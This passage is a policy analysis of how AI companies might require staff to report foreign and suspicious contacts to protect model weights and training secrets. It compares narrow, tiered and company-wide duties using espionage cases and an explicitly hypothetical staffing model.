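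People with government clearances can appeal a denial or revocation, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for Employees*, a guide to SEAD 3 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An AI company could offer a similar but faster appeal, giving the employee written reasons and having someone outside the security team reconsider the decision within, say, two weeks. The appeal should also cover temporary suspensions, since losing access during a long review can cause most of the harm before anyone reaches a final decision.

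Staff need to believe that these protections are real. DCSA's *Background Investigations*, an archived 2020 page, assures people that seeking help for stress does not reflect badly on their judgment. An AI company could give a similar assurance about foreign friends, but a record of outcomes would be more persuasive. If staff filed 140 reports in a year and two led to a loss of access, the company could publish those totals. For a very small compartment, it would have to combine several years of reports so that colleagues could not guess who had filed them.

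Reducing c is also worthwhile. ClearanceJobs notes that uncertainty about whom to tell can lead people to delay a report or never make it. A single named contact and a list of examples would remove much of this uncertainty, and anyone still unsure should be able to ask before giving a name.

### People who decline sensitive work

Before a company admits an employee to a compartment, it should tell her what she must report, who will read her reports, how long it will keep them and what could happen to her access. She can then agree to the terms or stay out. This is fairer than telling her afterward, when she can refuse only by giving up work she already has.

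Some people will turn down access to avoid having to report their contacts. A researcher may not want to give her employer the names of her parents' friends in Tehran, or may have promised a friend not to discuss his immigration status. The studies of people with clearances do not measure how many people do this, and there seem to be no figures for AI companies. The behavior of the pilots who avoided doctors suggests that a reporting rule can make people avoid whatever would trigger it, but they were protecting a career they already had.

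The sensitive teams would lose more talent from abroad, because the duty is much heavier for foreign staff. Over time, these teams could consist mostly of people with few foreign ties, even if the company never intended this. Security staff might welcome that, but the research could suffer if the best person for the project was among those who declined.

Consent also means little if refusal ends a career. If every promotion requires work in a compartment, staff will sign whatever the company asks them to sign, and some will then conceal the contacts they wanted to keep private. The company therefore needs worthwhile jobs outside the compartments, and it should not treat refusal as a sign of guilt. Sanitized summaries, like the one Dr. Chen received, would let some of the people who refuse contribute without entering a compartment. A narrow duty at least leaves room for such jobs, because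 an employee who refused a company-wide duty to report routine contacts would have to leave the company.

Someone who declines access still has the same friends and still works near people who have access. Under a narrow duty, she would not have to report any of those friendships, which is acceptable for routine contacts if the compartment keeps the weights and algorithmic secrets from her.

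## What would a duty limited to staff with access miss?

A thief who wants model weights can start with someone who cannot copy them. A duty limited to staff with access would therefore leave some useful contacts unreported. How much this matters depends on what else protects the company at that point.

### What worried RAND's experts

Participants in the 2025 workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence (attacks that work through people) as the highest-priority category of threat. It has seven methods: bribery, extortion, seduction, planting job candidates, gaining financial or legal leverage over the company itself, exploiting former employees, and elicitation (drawing out information through apparently innocent conversation). The last two do not appear in RAND's earlier catalog of threats to model weights. They matter more for secrets than for weights because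 people can pass secrets on by talking.

The experts also judged several attacks feasible for the weakest class of attacker, a single person with a few days and up to $1,000. Two of these involve people: social engineering, which means tricking employees into helping an attack, and the risk from former employees. Others exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that such attacks require little skill because they succeed mainly through the defender's own failures.

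This is a good argument for training everyone. Anyone with a company email address can be sent a link to a fake login page, and training only compartment members would leave other staff less prepared to recognize it.

This is a much weaker argument for making everyone report their contacts. An attacker with $1,000 and a free week doesn't have time to befriend an accountant. He will probably send a fake login page or call the help desk, and a duty to report foreign contacts would prevent neither. RAND lists social engineering under credential theft, not human intelligence.

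The experts also did not rate which employees attackers would choose. Much of their concern was about accidental leaks, such as staff letting something slip in a conference talk or over dinner. People who don't notice they have given away a secret can't report it under any rule, so training has to come first.

### Contacts that begin before access

Suppose a man befriends an engineer at a climbing gym while she works on the company's billing system. Two years later she is nominated to join a team that handles weights. If they are still friends, she reports him then. The company learns of the friendship two years late, but she had little sensitive information to give him during those years.

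The problem is worse if the climber has already got something from the engineer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a form of extortion in which an adversary persuades someone to take a small improper step, pretends it is unimportant, and later threatens to turn the person in for it. For example, the climber might have paid the engineer $800 for a "market survey" about how her company organizes its teams, then stopped coming to the gym. She would have no current contact to report at nomination. Once she had access to the weights, he could return and threaten to turn her in for taking the money.

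The company can close much of this gap by asking about the past when it nominates her. The SF-86, the US government's clearance questionnaire, asks about close or continuing foreign contacts over the previous seven years. Three or four years might be enough for an AI company, and a longer period would make researchers from abroad list many of their university friends. The company could also ask narrower questions about outside payments, requests for internal information and anyone who could pressure the candidate. It should promise not to punish small past mistakes disclosed at this stage, because otherwise the engineer has a strong reason to leave out the $800.

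Asking staff about past contacts when they gain access works well for friendships and paid work, but badly for strangers, because few people remember a man who asked odd questions at a party three years ago. Some of these contacts will still be missed, though this is not very serious when the person he questioned had no secrets to give.

### Approaches to colleagues

A product manager with no access to model weights or algorithmic secrets can still introduce a stranger to a researcher who has it. He can also lend his badge, let someone use his account to impersonate him, or pass on a threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think researchers are easy targets for such approaches because they are used to open collaboration, so a request framed as professional interest seems normal. Remote workers also have fewer chances to ask a colleague in passing whether she really sent an email.

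Compartments are the main defense. In RAND's example of Dr. Chen's company, a thief who takes over every system in her compartment at level 3 gets only a sanitized summary of the other team's training recipe. At level 4, the compartments use separate encryption keys, so a thief who controls every server in one still can't read anything stored in the other.

A narrow duty therefore probably has its widest gap at level 2, where an employee may hold sensitive material without appearing on any list. At level 1 the duty covers practically everyone. If RAND is right about current practice, many leading developers may be at about level 2 now.

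The stranger also has to meet a covered person eventually. If the product manager introduces him to a researcher with access to weights, the researcher must report him. But by then the company has lost time and the chance to spot a pattern, and compartments do not make up for this. The same man may have tried four other product managers first, and under a narrow duty none of them had to report it. A security officer with all four reports would have recognized his name when the researcher's report arrived.

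A duty limited to staff with access could also miss attempts to gain leverage over the company itself. RAND's catalog includes investments or grants that look innocent at first but that an adversary later uses to force access. Investors deal with finance staff, lawyers and directors, many of whom will have no access to protected files. A company would do better to cover these people with its conflict-of-interest rules than to extend contact reporting to everyone.

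### Elicitation at conferences

This gap arises because a conversation at a technical conference does not look like a reportable contact. The people most worth questioning there are usually covered by the duty already, so extending it to more staff would do little to close the gap.

RAND's analysis of the workshop treats secrets as ideas that someone could share in a 30-minute call, and counts knowledge of what does not work as part of their value. Suppose a stranger at a poster session asks a researcher whether her team has tried a certain training method, and she answers that they gave up on it. She may have saved a competitor months of work, but the government's three-part test would not require her to report the conversation, and neither would a company-wide duty that used the same test.

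A better rule would ask covered staff, after each conference, to name anyone who pressed them for unpublished details or wanted to continue the conversation privately. Online forums and chat groups, which RAND also lists as places for elicitation, would need a similar rule. RAND's level 4 adds a review of papers and posts that touch on sensitive work, which helps with the prepared talk but not with the questions afterward. Even if the duty covered more staff, nobody would report a questioner skillful enough to go unnoticed.

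### Former employees

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some former employees disclose secrets to get ahead at a competitor or for ideological reasons, and others by accident. The RAND team recommends screening people when they leave and warning them clearly about the consequences of unauthorized sharing.

The company can keep the full duty on someone who has only changed teams, but a continuing duty on someone who has left would have to be much lighter. She might agree that, for a year or two, she will tell her old employer if anyone offers her money for its secrets or pressures her to reveal them, but she would not have to report friends or travel. Federal law requires some former intelligence officers to report work for foreign governments, and that duty also doesn't cover acquaintances.

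The company could hardly enforce the agreement, so it would mostly serve as a reminder and provide a phone number to call. It is worth having because the burden is small, but it would leave most of the gap open.

### Contractors

A narrow duty can cover contractors who open protected files, but it misses contractors such as cleaners and builders, who work near the secrets but aren't authorized to see them.

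In 2004, according to the RAND report, Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. No reporting duty would have helped, because the workers were the spies. A duty could help when a spy approaches an honest contractor, for instance by offering a cleaner $2,000 to leave a small device under a table. She works for another firm and may be afraid of losing her shifts if she reports the offer. The AI company could require the firm to report such approaches, and give the firm's workers a number they can call directly.

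Compartmentalizing information offers little protection against a microphone, so RAND's level 4 relies on soundproof rooms, a ban on outside devices and monitoring for hidden radios. Those measures would protect a meeting room better than requiring the whole workforce to report contacts.

### Valuable material outside the compartments

A narrow duty can also miss a theft if the company limits it to staff with access to the wrong material. RAND's definition of algorithmic secrets excludes computing power and raw data, but includes methods for spreading training across many chips and for running finished models more efficiently. A company that followed it might restrict access to its training software and exempt its chip designers from reporting contacts.

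To include staff whom the narrow duty misses, a company could base it on the sensitivity of what they can access, whatever the type of material. Chip designs would then count if losing them would hurt the company as much as losing a training method. But customer contracts and product plans are valuable too, so it would be hard to decide which categories to exclude, and each one added would bring the duty closer to covering the whole company.

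### Three cases

The table shows what a reporting duty limited to staff with access to model weights or algorithmic secrets would have done in three real cases, at Google, Tesla and xAI. It leaves aside any rules the companies may have had of their own.

| Case | Covered at first contact? | Was the contact reportable? | Would a report have come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Doubtful | Yes, as a conflict of interest | Partly; the copying had already begun |
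| Employee at Tesla | Probably not | Yes, once the visitor offered money | Yes |
| Former engineer at xAI | Almost certainly | Only if the rule covered job offers | Possibly |

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and The Wire China describes him as mid-level. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The department lists secrets about Google's AI chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, but no model weights. Some of the software might count as an algorithmic secret under RAND's definition, but the chip designs probably would not, so whether a narrow duty covered him would have depended on how Google defined its compartments.

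Ding's outside ties were clearly reportable. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company in China. A duty to report only contacts with foreign officials and suspected spies would have missed these ties. The judge found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, according to an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

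The original indictment dated Ding's first upload to May 21, 2022, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, so he began copying before the first talks that prosecutors described. An honest report in June would have come too late for the files he had already copied. But he kept copying for about ten more months, and he did not download the material to his own computer until December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

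Ding would probably not have made that report under any rule, since he was already breaking one that applied to him. The Justice Department's original indictment describes employment terms that barred him from outside work directly related to Google's business. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

Other people were better placed to report something. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's Google badge several times to make it look as if Ding was at the office while he was in China promoting his company. A duty to report one's own foreign contacts would not have required the intern to report this, even if it covered all staff, but a rule that everyone must report requests to evade security would have. The report might have come after most of the copying, since Ding set up the company only in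 2023, but it could still have led Google to look at his account sooner.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use Ding's case to illustrate the risk from former employees, citing the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (2025). It is a poor example of that risk, because Ding did the copying and started his company while he still worked at Google.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day short of a year in prison. MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that he is appealing. Hess (2026)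 reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him.

The Tesla case went much better for the company. In July 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, contacted an employee of Tesla's Nevada factory over WhatsApp and arranged to visit him. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, they socialized before Kriuchkov offered him money, eventually $1 million, to put malware on the company's network. Kriuchkov's associates planned to steal data and demand a ransom for it. The employee told Tesla, Tesla told the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov in August. He pleaded guilty the next year.

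The plan needed someone who could get malware onto the network, and far more people can do that than can open a company's most secret files. A narrow duty would therefore probably have exempted a similar employee at an AI company. The early messages were at most routine contact, but the offer was plainly a suspicious approach, and the employee reported it before the plan could go ahead.

This is a good reason to want reports from staff outside the compartments. It is weaker evidence for requiring them, because it is unclear whether a company rule or the employee's own judgment led him to report the offer. The case is also public because he reported it, while cases where an employee takes the money and is never caught stay unknown. One success is therefore little evidence of how often people report such offers.

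In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly before resigning and had accepted a job at OpenAI, a competitor. If the allegations are true, he worked directly with the sort of secrets that a narrow duty protects, so the duty would have covered him well before OpenAI made an offer.

But an offer from an American competitor is not a foreign contact. It could count as a conflict of interest under RAND's relationship disclosure, and a report made before he copied the files might have let xAI restrict his access in time. Few people tell their employer about a job offer before deciding to take it, though, and a rule requiring this would be very unpopular in an industry where researchers often change companies. Extending the duty to the rest of xAI's staff would have added nothing. Logging unusual downloads and quickly removing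 access at resignation seem better suited to this kind of case.

Some older thefts also involved secrets other than model weights. Anthony Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 trade-secret counts and was sentenced to 18 months in prison for taking material from Google's self-driving car program, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He too had gone on to work for a rival. President Trump later pardoned him.

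### Voluntary reports from everyone else

RAND's level 2 reporting channel could take voluntary reports from exempt staff, contractors and people who have left, if it accepts concerns about outsiders as well as colleagues. Staff should be able to send a two-line message without deciding whether the stranger was a spy. They should also get an answer, since people who hear nothing may not report again.

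Inviting exempt employees to report approaches will produce fewer reports than a well-enforced rule, but the difference may be small. In a made-up example, strangers approach twelve exempt employees in a year and seven report it voluntarily. A duty could add at most five reports, and would probably add fewer, because some of the five did not recognize the approach and others have something to hide. If only one of the twelve volunteered a report, the case for a duty would be much stronger. A company with a voluntary channel should therefore look into approaches it learns about in other ways and ask why nobody reported them.

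Requiring reports from more employees would directly reduce only one of the remaining gaps, which is that exempt staff may recognize an approach and not mention it. It would not make someone like Ding disclose a company he was hiding, help a researcher notice that a friendly stranger had questioned her, or reach former employees. To reduce that one gap, a company could require exempt staff to report suspicious approaches without asking about their friends.

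## How do narrow, company-wide and tiered duties compare?

A hypothetical AI company with 4,000 employees illustrates how the burden of a tiered duty might compare with that of narrow and company-wide duties. Under its tiered duty, all employees report suspicious approaches, but only those with sensitive access report routine contacts, which is roughly what the US government requires of its own employees. Every figure is an assumption, because no AI developer appears to have published how many contact reports it receives or how often outsiders approach its staff.

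- 540 employees have access to model weights or algorithmic secrets.
- Anyone with a duty to report routine contacts files six reports a year, including any report of a suspicious approach.
- A security officer spends 30 minutes on each report.
- Outsiders make 20 real approaches a year, 12 to the 540 and 8 to the other 3,460 employees.
- Employees report half of the approaches that they have a duty to report, and none of the others.
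- Under the tiered duty, the other 3,460 employees file 346 reports of suspicious approaches, or one for every ten people. Four of these concern real approaches and the rest are false alarms.

| Duty | Reports a year | Hours of review | Real approaches the company hears of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3,240 | 1,620 | 6 |
| Company-wide | 24,000 | 12,000 | 10 |
| Tiered | 3,586 | 1,793 | 10 |

If a security officer works 1,800 hours a year, the narrow and tiered duties would each occupy about one officer, while the company-wide duty would need six or seven. Compared with the narrow duty, the tiered duty would bring in reports of four more approaches for 173 extra hours of work, or about 43 hours per approach. The company-wide duty would bring in reports of the same four, but officers would spend 10,380 extra hours, or about 2,600 per approach, handling 20,760 reports from staff without access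 to weights or secrets.

However, this example favors the tiered duty by assuming that the company learns of an approach only when the employee recognizes and reports it. Under that assumption, routine reports have no value of their own, and a company-wide duty can never do better than a tiered one.

### What would change the ranking?

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many of the 20 real approaches the company would hear about.

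| Change | Narrow | Company-wide | Tiered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Only 2 approaches go to the other 3,460 employees | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 approaches go to them | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Fatigue cuts reporting to 20 percent under the company-wide duty | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| The other 3,460 ignore any duty to report | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| They report half of approaches with no duty at all | 10 | 10 | 10 |
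| Routine reports expose half of the approaches that employees miss | 9 | 15 | 13 |

The narrow duty works well only if spies can pick out the staff with access. In the original example, each of the 540 is nearly ten times as likely as any other employee to be approached. A spy who has read the company's papers and looked up its staff online might be that selective. A spy who starts with whichever employee they meet at a playground probably would not be, and the narrow duty would then miss most approaches.

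Reporting fatigue hurts the company-wide duty most. Someone who has filled in five forms about cousins and classmates may come to see reporting as a chore and not think to report a stranger's odd question. If that cut the reporting rate from 50 to 30 percent, the company-wide duty would produce reports of six approaches, the same as the narrow duty, but would take more than seven times the work. Nobody seems to have measured this effect at an AI company, so the 30 percent figure is a break-even point rather than an estimate.

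The officers who read the reports can also fall behind. Two officers with 3,600 hours between them could read 7,200 of the 24,000 reports. If they picked reports at random, they would find about three of the ten real approaches. They could find far more if staff marked suspicious approaches and the officers read those first, but 16,800 of the reports that employees had to write would still go unread.

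The tiered duty improves on the narrow one only if requiring reports changes what the other 3,460 employees do. If they ignore the requirement, the company learns of six approaches, as it would under a narrow duty, and may still have to read the false alarms. If they would have reported half of the approaches voluntarily, the requirement also adds nothing. The original example assumes that nobody volunteers, which biases the comparison against the narrow duty. A company could invite voluntary reports for a year, require them the next year and compare the totals, but with eight approaches a year, the difference could easily be due to chance.

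A company-wide duty is better than a tiered one only if routine reports are valuable in themselves. For example, an employee without sensitive access may never realize that a new friend is a spy, but the security team may identify him from the name in her routine report. In the last row of the table, this happens often enough for the company-wide duty to bring in two more approaches than the tiered one. Those two take 10,207 hours of work, or almost three working years of an officer's time for each. A company might accept that to protect a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but a spy who befriends someone without access is still several steps away from stealing it. A private company also cannot check the friend's name against intelligence files, so the rate of one half used in that row is probably too high.

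Software could soon reduce the hours needed to review reports. If it sorted them and an officer spent five minutes on each, the company-wide duty would take 2,000 hours instead of 12,000. AI companies are better placed than most to build such software. Any objection to asking all staff about their friends would then need a reason other than the security team's time.

### A tiered proposal for vetting

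A July 2026 article in Just Security proposed that AI companies vet employees in tiers, though it did not propose tiers for contact reporting. For most employees, the company would only check their immigration status and search for their names on government lists. For people who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it would review their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. For the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards, it would adapt the government's security clearance guidelines, whose criteria include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. It would also give this last group a detailed questionnaire and continue vetting them after granting access.

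The middle group exists because a model's answers can contain controlled technical information. An employee who runs a weapons test may receive such information even if she cannot copy the weights. The article therefore calls for companies to log staff prompts to internal models and the models' answers, since file-access records would miss information that a model generates on request.

A company that used these groups for contact reporting would have to watch the size of the middle group. Suppose 1,500 people at the invented company, including the 540, can query unreleased models. If all of them had to report routine contacts, and one in ten of the remaining 2,500 employees reported a suspicious approach, the company would receive 9,250 reports and spend 4,625 hours on them, more than two and a half times the load of the original tiered duty. The company would do better to ask the extra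 960 people about their contacts once, when they get access, and require continuing reports only from the 540.

The groups also leave out people who know a secret training method but don't handle weights or test models. Just Security lists source code among the things that make a role sensitive but doesn't assign these people to a group. The SL5 Standard's sensitivity levels have much the same problem.

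Vetting does not require anyone to report later changes. Continuing vetting of the top group comes closer to a reporting duty, but the employer does the checking. Nothing in the article would require an engineer who met the Portuguese academic a year after her review to mention him. To turn the scheme into a reporting duty, a company would have to require staff to update their answers.

### Where the tiers come from

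The scheme borrows from export control. Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country and may require a license. *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains how an employer applies. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé that accounts for every gap in work or study. Once a year the employer must report whether the person's immigration or job status has changed.

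The employer also submits a technology control plan describing how it will keep controlled technology from foreign staff who aren't authorized to see it. Defense contractors need such a plan when they hire a foreign national, according to the U.S. Army's *Technology Control Plan*. Just Security reports that the bureau looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. With a good plan, most employees get the access their work requires, and the company isolates the few cases that need a license or another control.

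That is a sensible model for a reporting duty that follows access, except that these plans exist to control what foreigners may see. A contact-reporting duty modeled on them could easily miss the American engineer who owes a friend $80,000. It could also miss permanent residents, because the license requirement for deemed exports does not apply to them.

The phrase "substantive contacts" comes from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military goods and technical data. The section lets a foreign company that lawfully receives unclassified US defense technology share it with employees who hold other nationalities, without getting US approval for each one. To qualify, eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* (2026) requires the company either to rely on a security clearance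 from its own government or to have the employee sign a nondisclosure agreement and screen them for substantive contacts with restricted countries. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its nationals, business relationships, a home there and pay from there. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to US officials on request.

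The screening requirement is narrow. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, a company has to screen only people who need the controlled material and do not already hold a clearance. Everyone else is exempt, whatever their nationality. The document calls "substantive contact" a discretionary standard and tells companies to work out doubtful cases themselves before asking the government.

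Before this rule, foreign companies in effect had to collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011), a law firm's note, reports that the State Department changed the policy because of the administrative burden and conflicts with foreign human rights laws, including privacy and labor laws. One large US aerospace company wanted to return to the pre-1999 rules, which required no extra licensing for dual and third-country national employees. The department considered and rejected this early on, according to the Federal Register (2011). It instead began asking about employees' ties rather than their origins.

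The change was smaller for some people than for others. Section 126.18 says that nationality alone does not bar anyone from access, and Just Security relies on that sentence, but the section also presumes a risk when an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China. A researcher from Shanghai who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, so her employer would have to presume that she was a risk unless the State Department decided otherwise. The section covers foreign companies and organizations, so an AI company in the United States would be using the test only by analogy. It could drop the presumption and look at what each contact involves.

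### Excluding people by nationality

A government could skip this sorting and bar all foreign nationals from advanced models, as the US government briefly did in 2026. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

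Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. On June 30 the department lifted the remaining controls, 18 days after the models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the models no longer needed a license even for a deemed export, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Foreign staff in the United States could therefore use them again.

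No employee's conduct prompted the order, which treated a Canadian safety researcher in San Francisco the same as an unknown customer overseas. Just Security warns that the department could impose similar controls on any company's next model. It also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at US companies, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected.

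If half of the invented company's 540 sensitive staff were foreign nationals, excluding them would take 270 people off their work. The company would still not hear of approaches to the other 270, on whom spies would presumably concentrate. Exclusion may usefully reduce the number of employees whom a foreign government can pressure through relatives at home, but it does not replace reports from the remaining staff.

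An arrest at OpenAI in October renewed attention to foreign staff. Amy Kremer, who chairs an advocacy group called Humans First, described foreign nationals at AI companies as part of a national security threat, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. She pointed out that a spy can learn things such as what a company is working on and who its partners are without stealing a model. If she is right, much more is worth protecting than weights and training methods. That supports requiring all staff to report approaches, but it doesn't explain why the duty should depend on citizenship.

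None of these rules suits the OpenAI case well. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, had been a permanent resident since 2020, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The ordinary deemed-export rules would therefore not have required a license for him. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights or source code. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* reports that he was not authorized to enter the conference room. If the allegations are true, a company that looked only at what his account could open would have misjudged the danger, and no reporting duty would have made him disclose the plan.

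### What has the government offered?

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That was a week before the order to Anthropic. The memorandum lists personnel vetting among the ways agencies may help AI companies and gives the agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. It does not specify which employees the agencies would help to vet or require anybody to report a contact.

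The deadline passed on October 3. News coverage since September does not appear to mention any agency vetting an AI company's staff under the memorandum, though agencies and companies might have reasons to keep such vetting quiet. The bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would not provide help with vetting either.

The memorandum says partnerships may also include sharing threat intelligence, which may matter more than vetting for contact reporting. If an agency warned a company that a certain investor or recruiter was working for a foreign service, the security team could search its reports for that name. A report that seemed routine when it was filed could then reveal an approach, which would make the last row of the second table more realistic.

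This would strengthen the case for collecting routine reports, but mostly from the 540 staff. If the company in turn shared names with intelligence agencies, it would be giving them a list of its employees' friends. People who would tell an employer about a friendship might not want the government to know, so the company should tell staff in advance whether it shares their reports.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep its counterintelligence information and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect secret sources and spare the company from handling material it cannot evaluate. But an employee who lost access this way might never learn which friendship had caused it, so an appeal would do little to help her.

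### What the numbers leave out

A routine report also contains facts about someone outside the company who never agreed to appear in its files. If each report names one person, a company-wide duty would put up to 24,000 names a year into the security team's database. All but 3,240 of those names would come from employees without sensitive access. The database would be worth stealing because it would show a spy who is close to whom. The tiered duty would add at most a few hundred names, mostly of strangers who asked questions.

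Following up on reports intrudes further. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm for certain background reports on a worker. According to Just Security, the employer must tell the worker in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the worker request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A company with 3,586 reports to consider could perhaps handle most inquiries itself, but it would be more tempted to hire outside investigators if it had 24,000.

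The average of six reports hides a large difference between employees. Suppose half of the 540 have most of their family and old friends abroad and file 11 reports each, while the other half file one. The average is still six, but at half an hour per report, the first group would spend five and a half hours a year reporting and the second 30 minutes. A company-wide duty would extend this imbalance to all 4,000 employees and fall especially heavily on researchers from China. Just Security cites a count in which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The article warns that these researchers can go elsewhere and that Beijing is recruiting them.

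A tiered duty puts this burden on fewer people but doesn't make it lighter for them. The company could lighten it by taking one list of relatives and old friends when someone gets access, and afterward asking only for new contacts and significant changes, as SEAD 3 does. It could also ask both citizens and foreigners about debts, outside pay and threats. Staff with foreign contacts would still have more to report, but colleagues without them would also have questions to answer.

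Resentment is harder to predict. Under a narrow or tiered duty, a researcher who has to report her new boyfriend may work beside a colleague who does not, and she may feel that the company is punishing her for doing important work. Higher pay for the sensitive jobs might help. Her colleague may be relieved, or may take the exemption as a sign that his own work does not matter much. A company-wide duty avoids that comparison but could annoy thousands of people who see no reason for it.

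Staff are more likely to accept the division into tiers if they can see how the company made it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense research institute RUSI, similarly argues that people affected by tiered access to AI models often have no published criteria and no clear recourse. An AI company could tell its staff which kinds of access bring the heavier duty without revealing what is in any compartment. An engineer who thought she was in the wrong tier could then ask for a review, and the company might find that she had lost the relevant access months ago.

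Who the duty covers also affects how other employees see their role in security. A receptionist who hears that only research staff must report contacts may reasonably conclude that the company doesn't want to hear about an inquisitive acquaintance. If so, a narrow duty would reduce the voluntary reports it relies on to fill its gaps, and the assumption that nobody volunteers would be less harsh than it looks. If he also had a duty to report approaches, he would know that his reports were welcome, even if he never had to make one.

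A tiered duty gives a spy another way to guess who has sensitive access, because only those employees have to report their flatmates. The company could reduce this risk by using one form for every kind of report, giving everyone the same short training, and putting the extra questions on a page that only those 540 employees can open.
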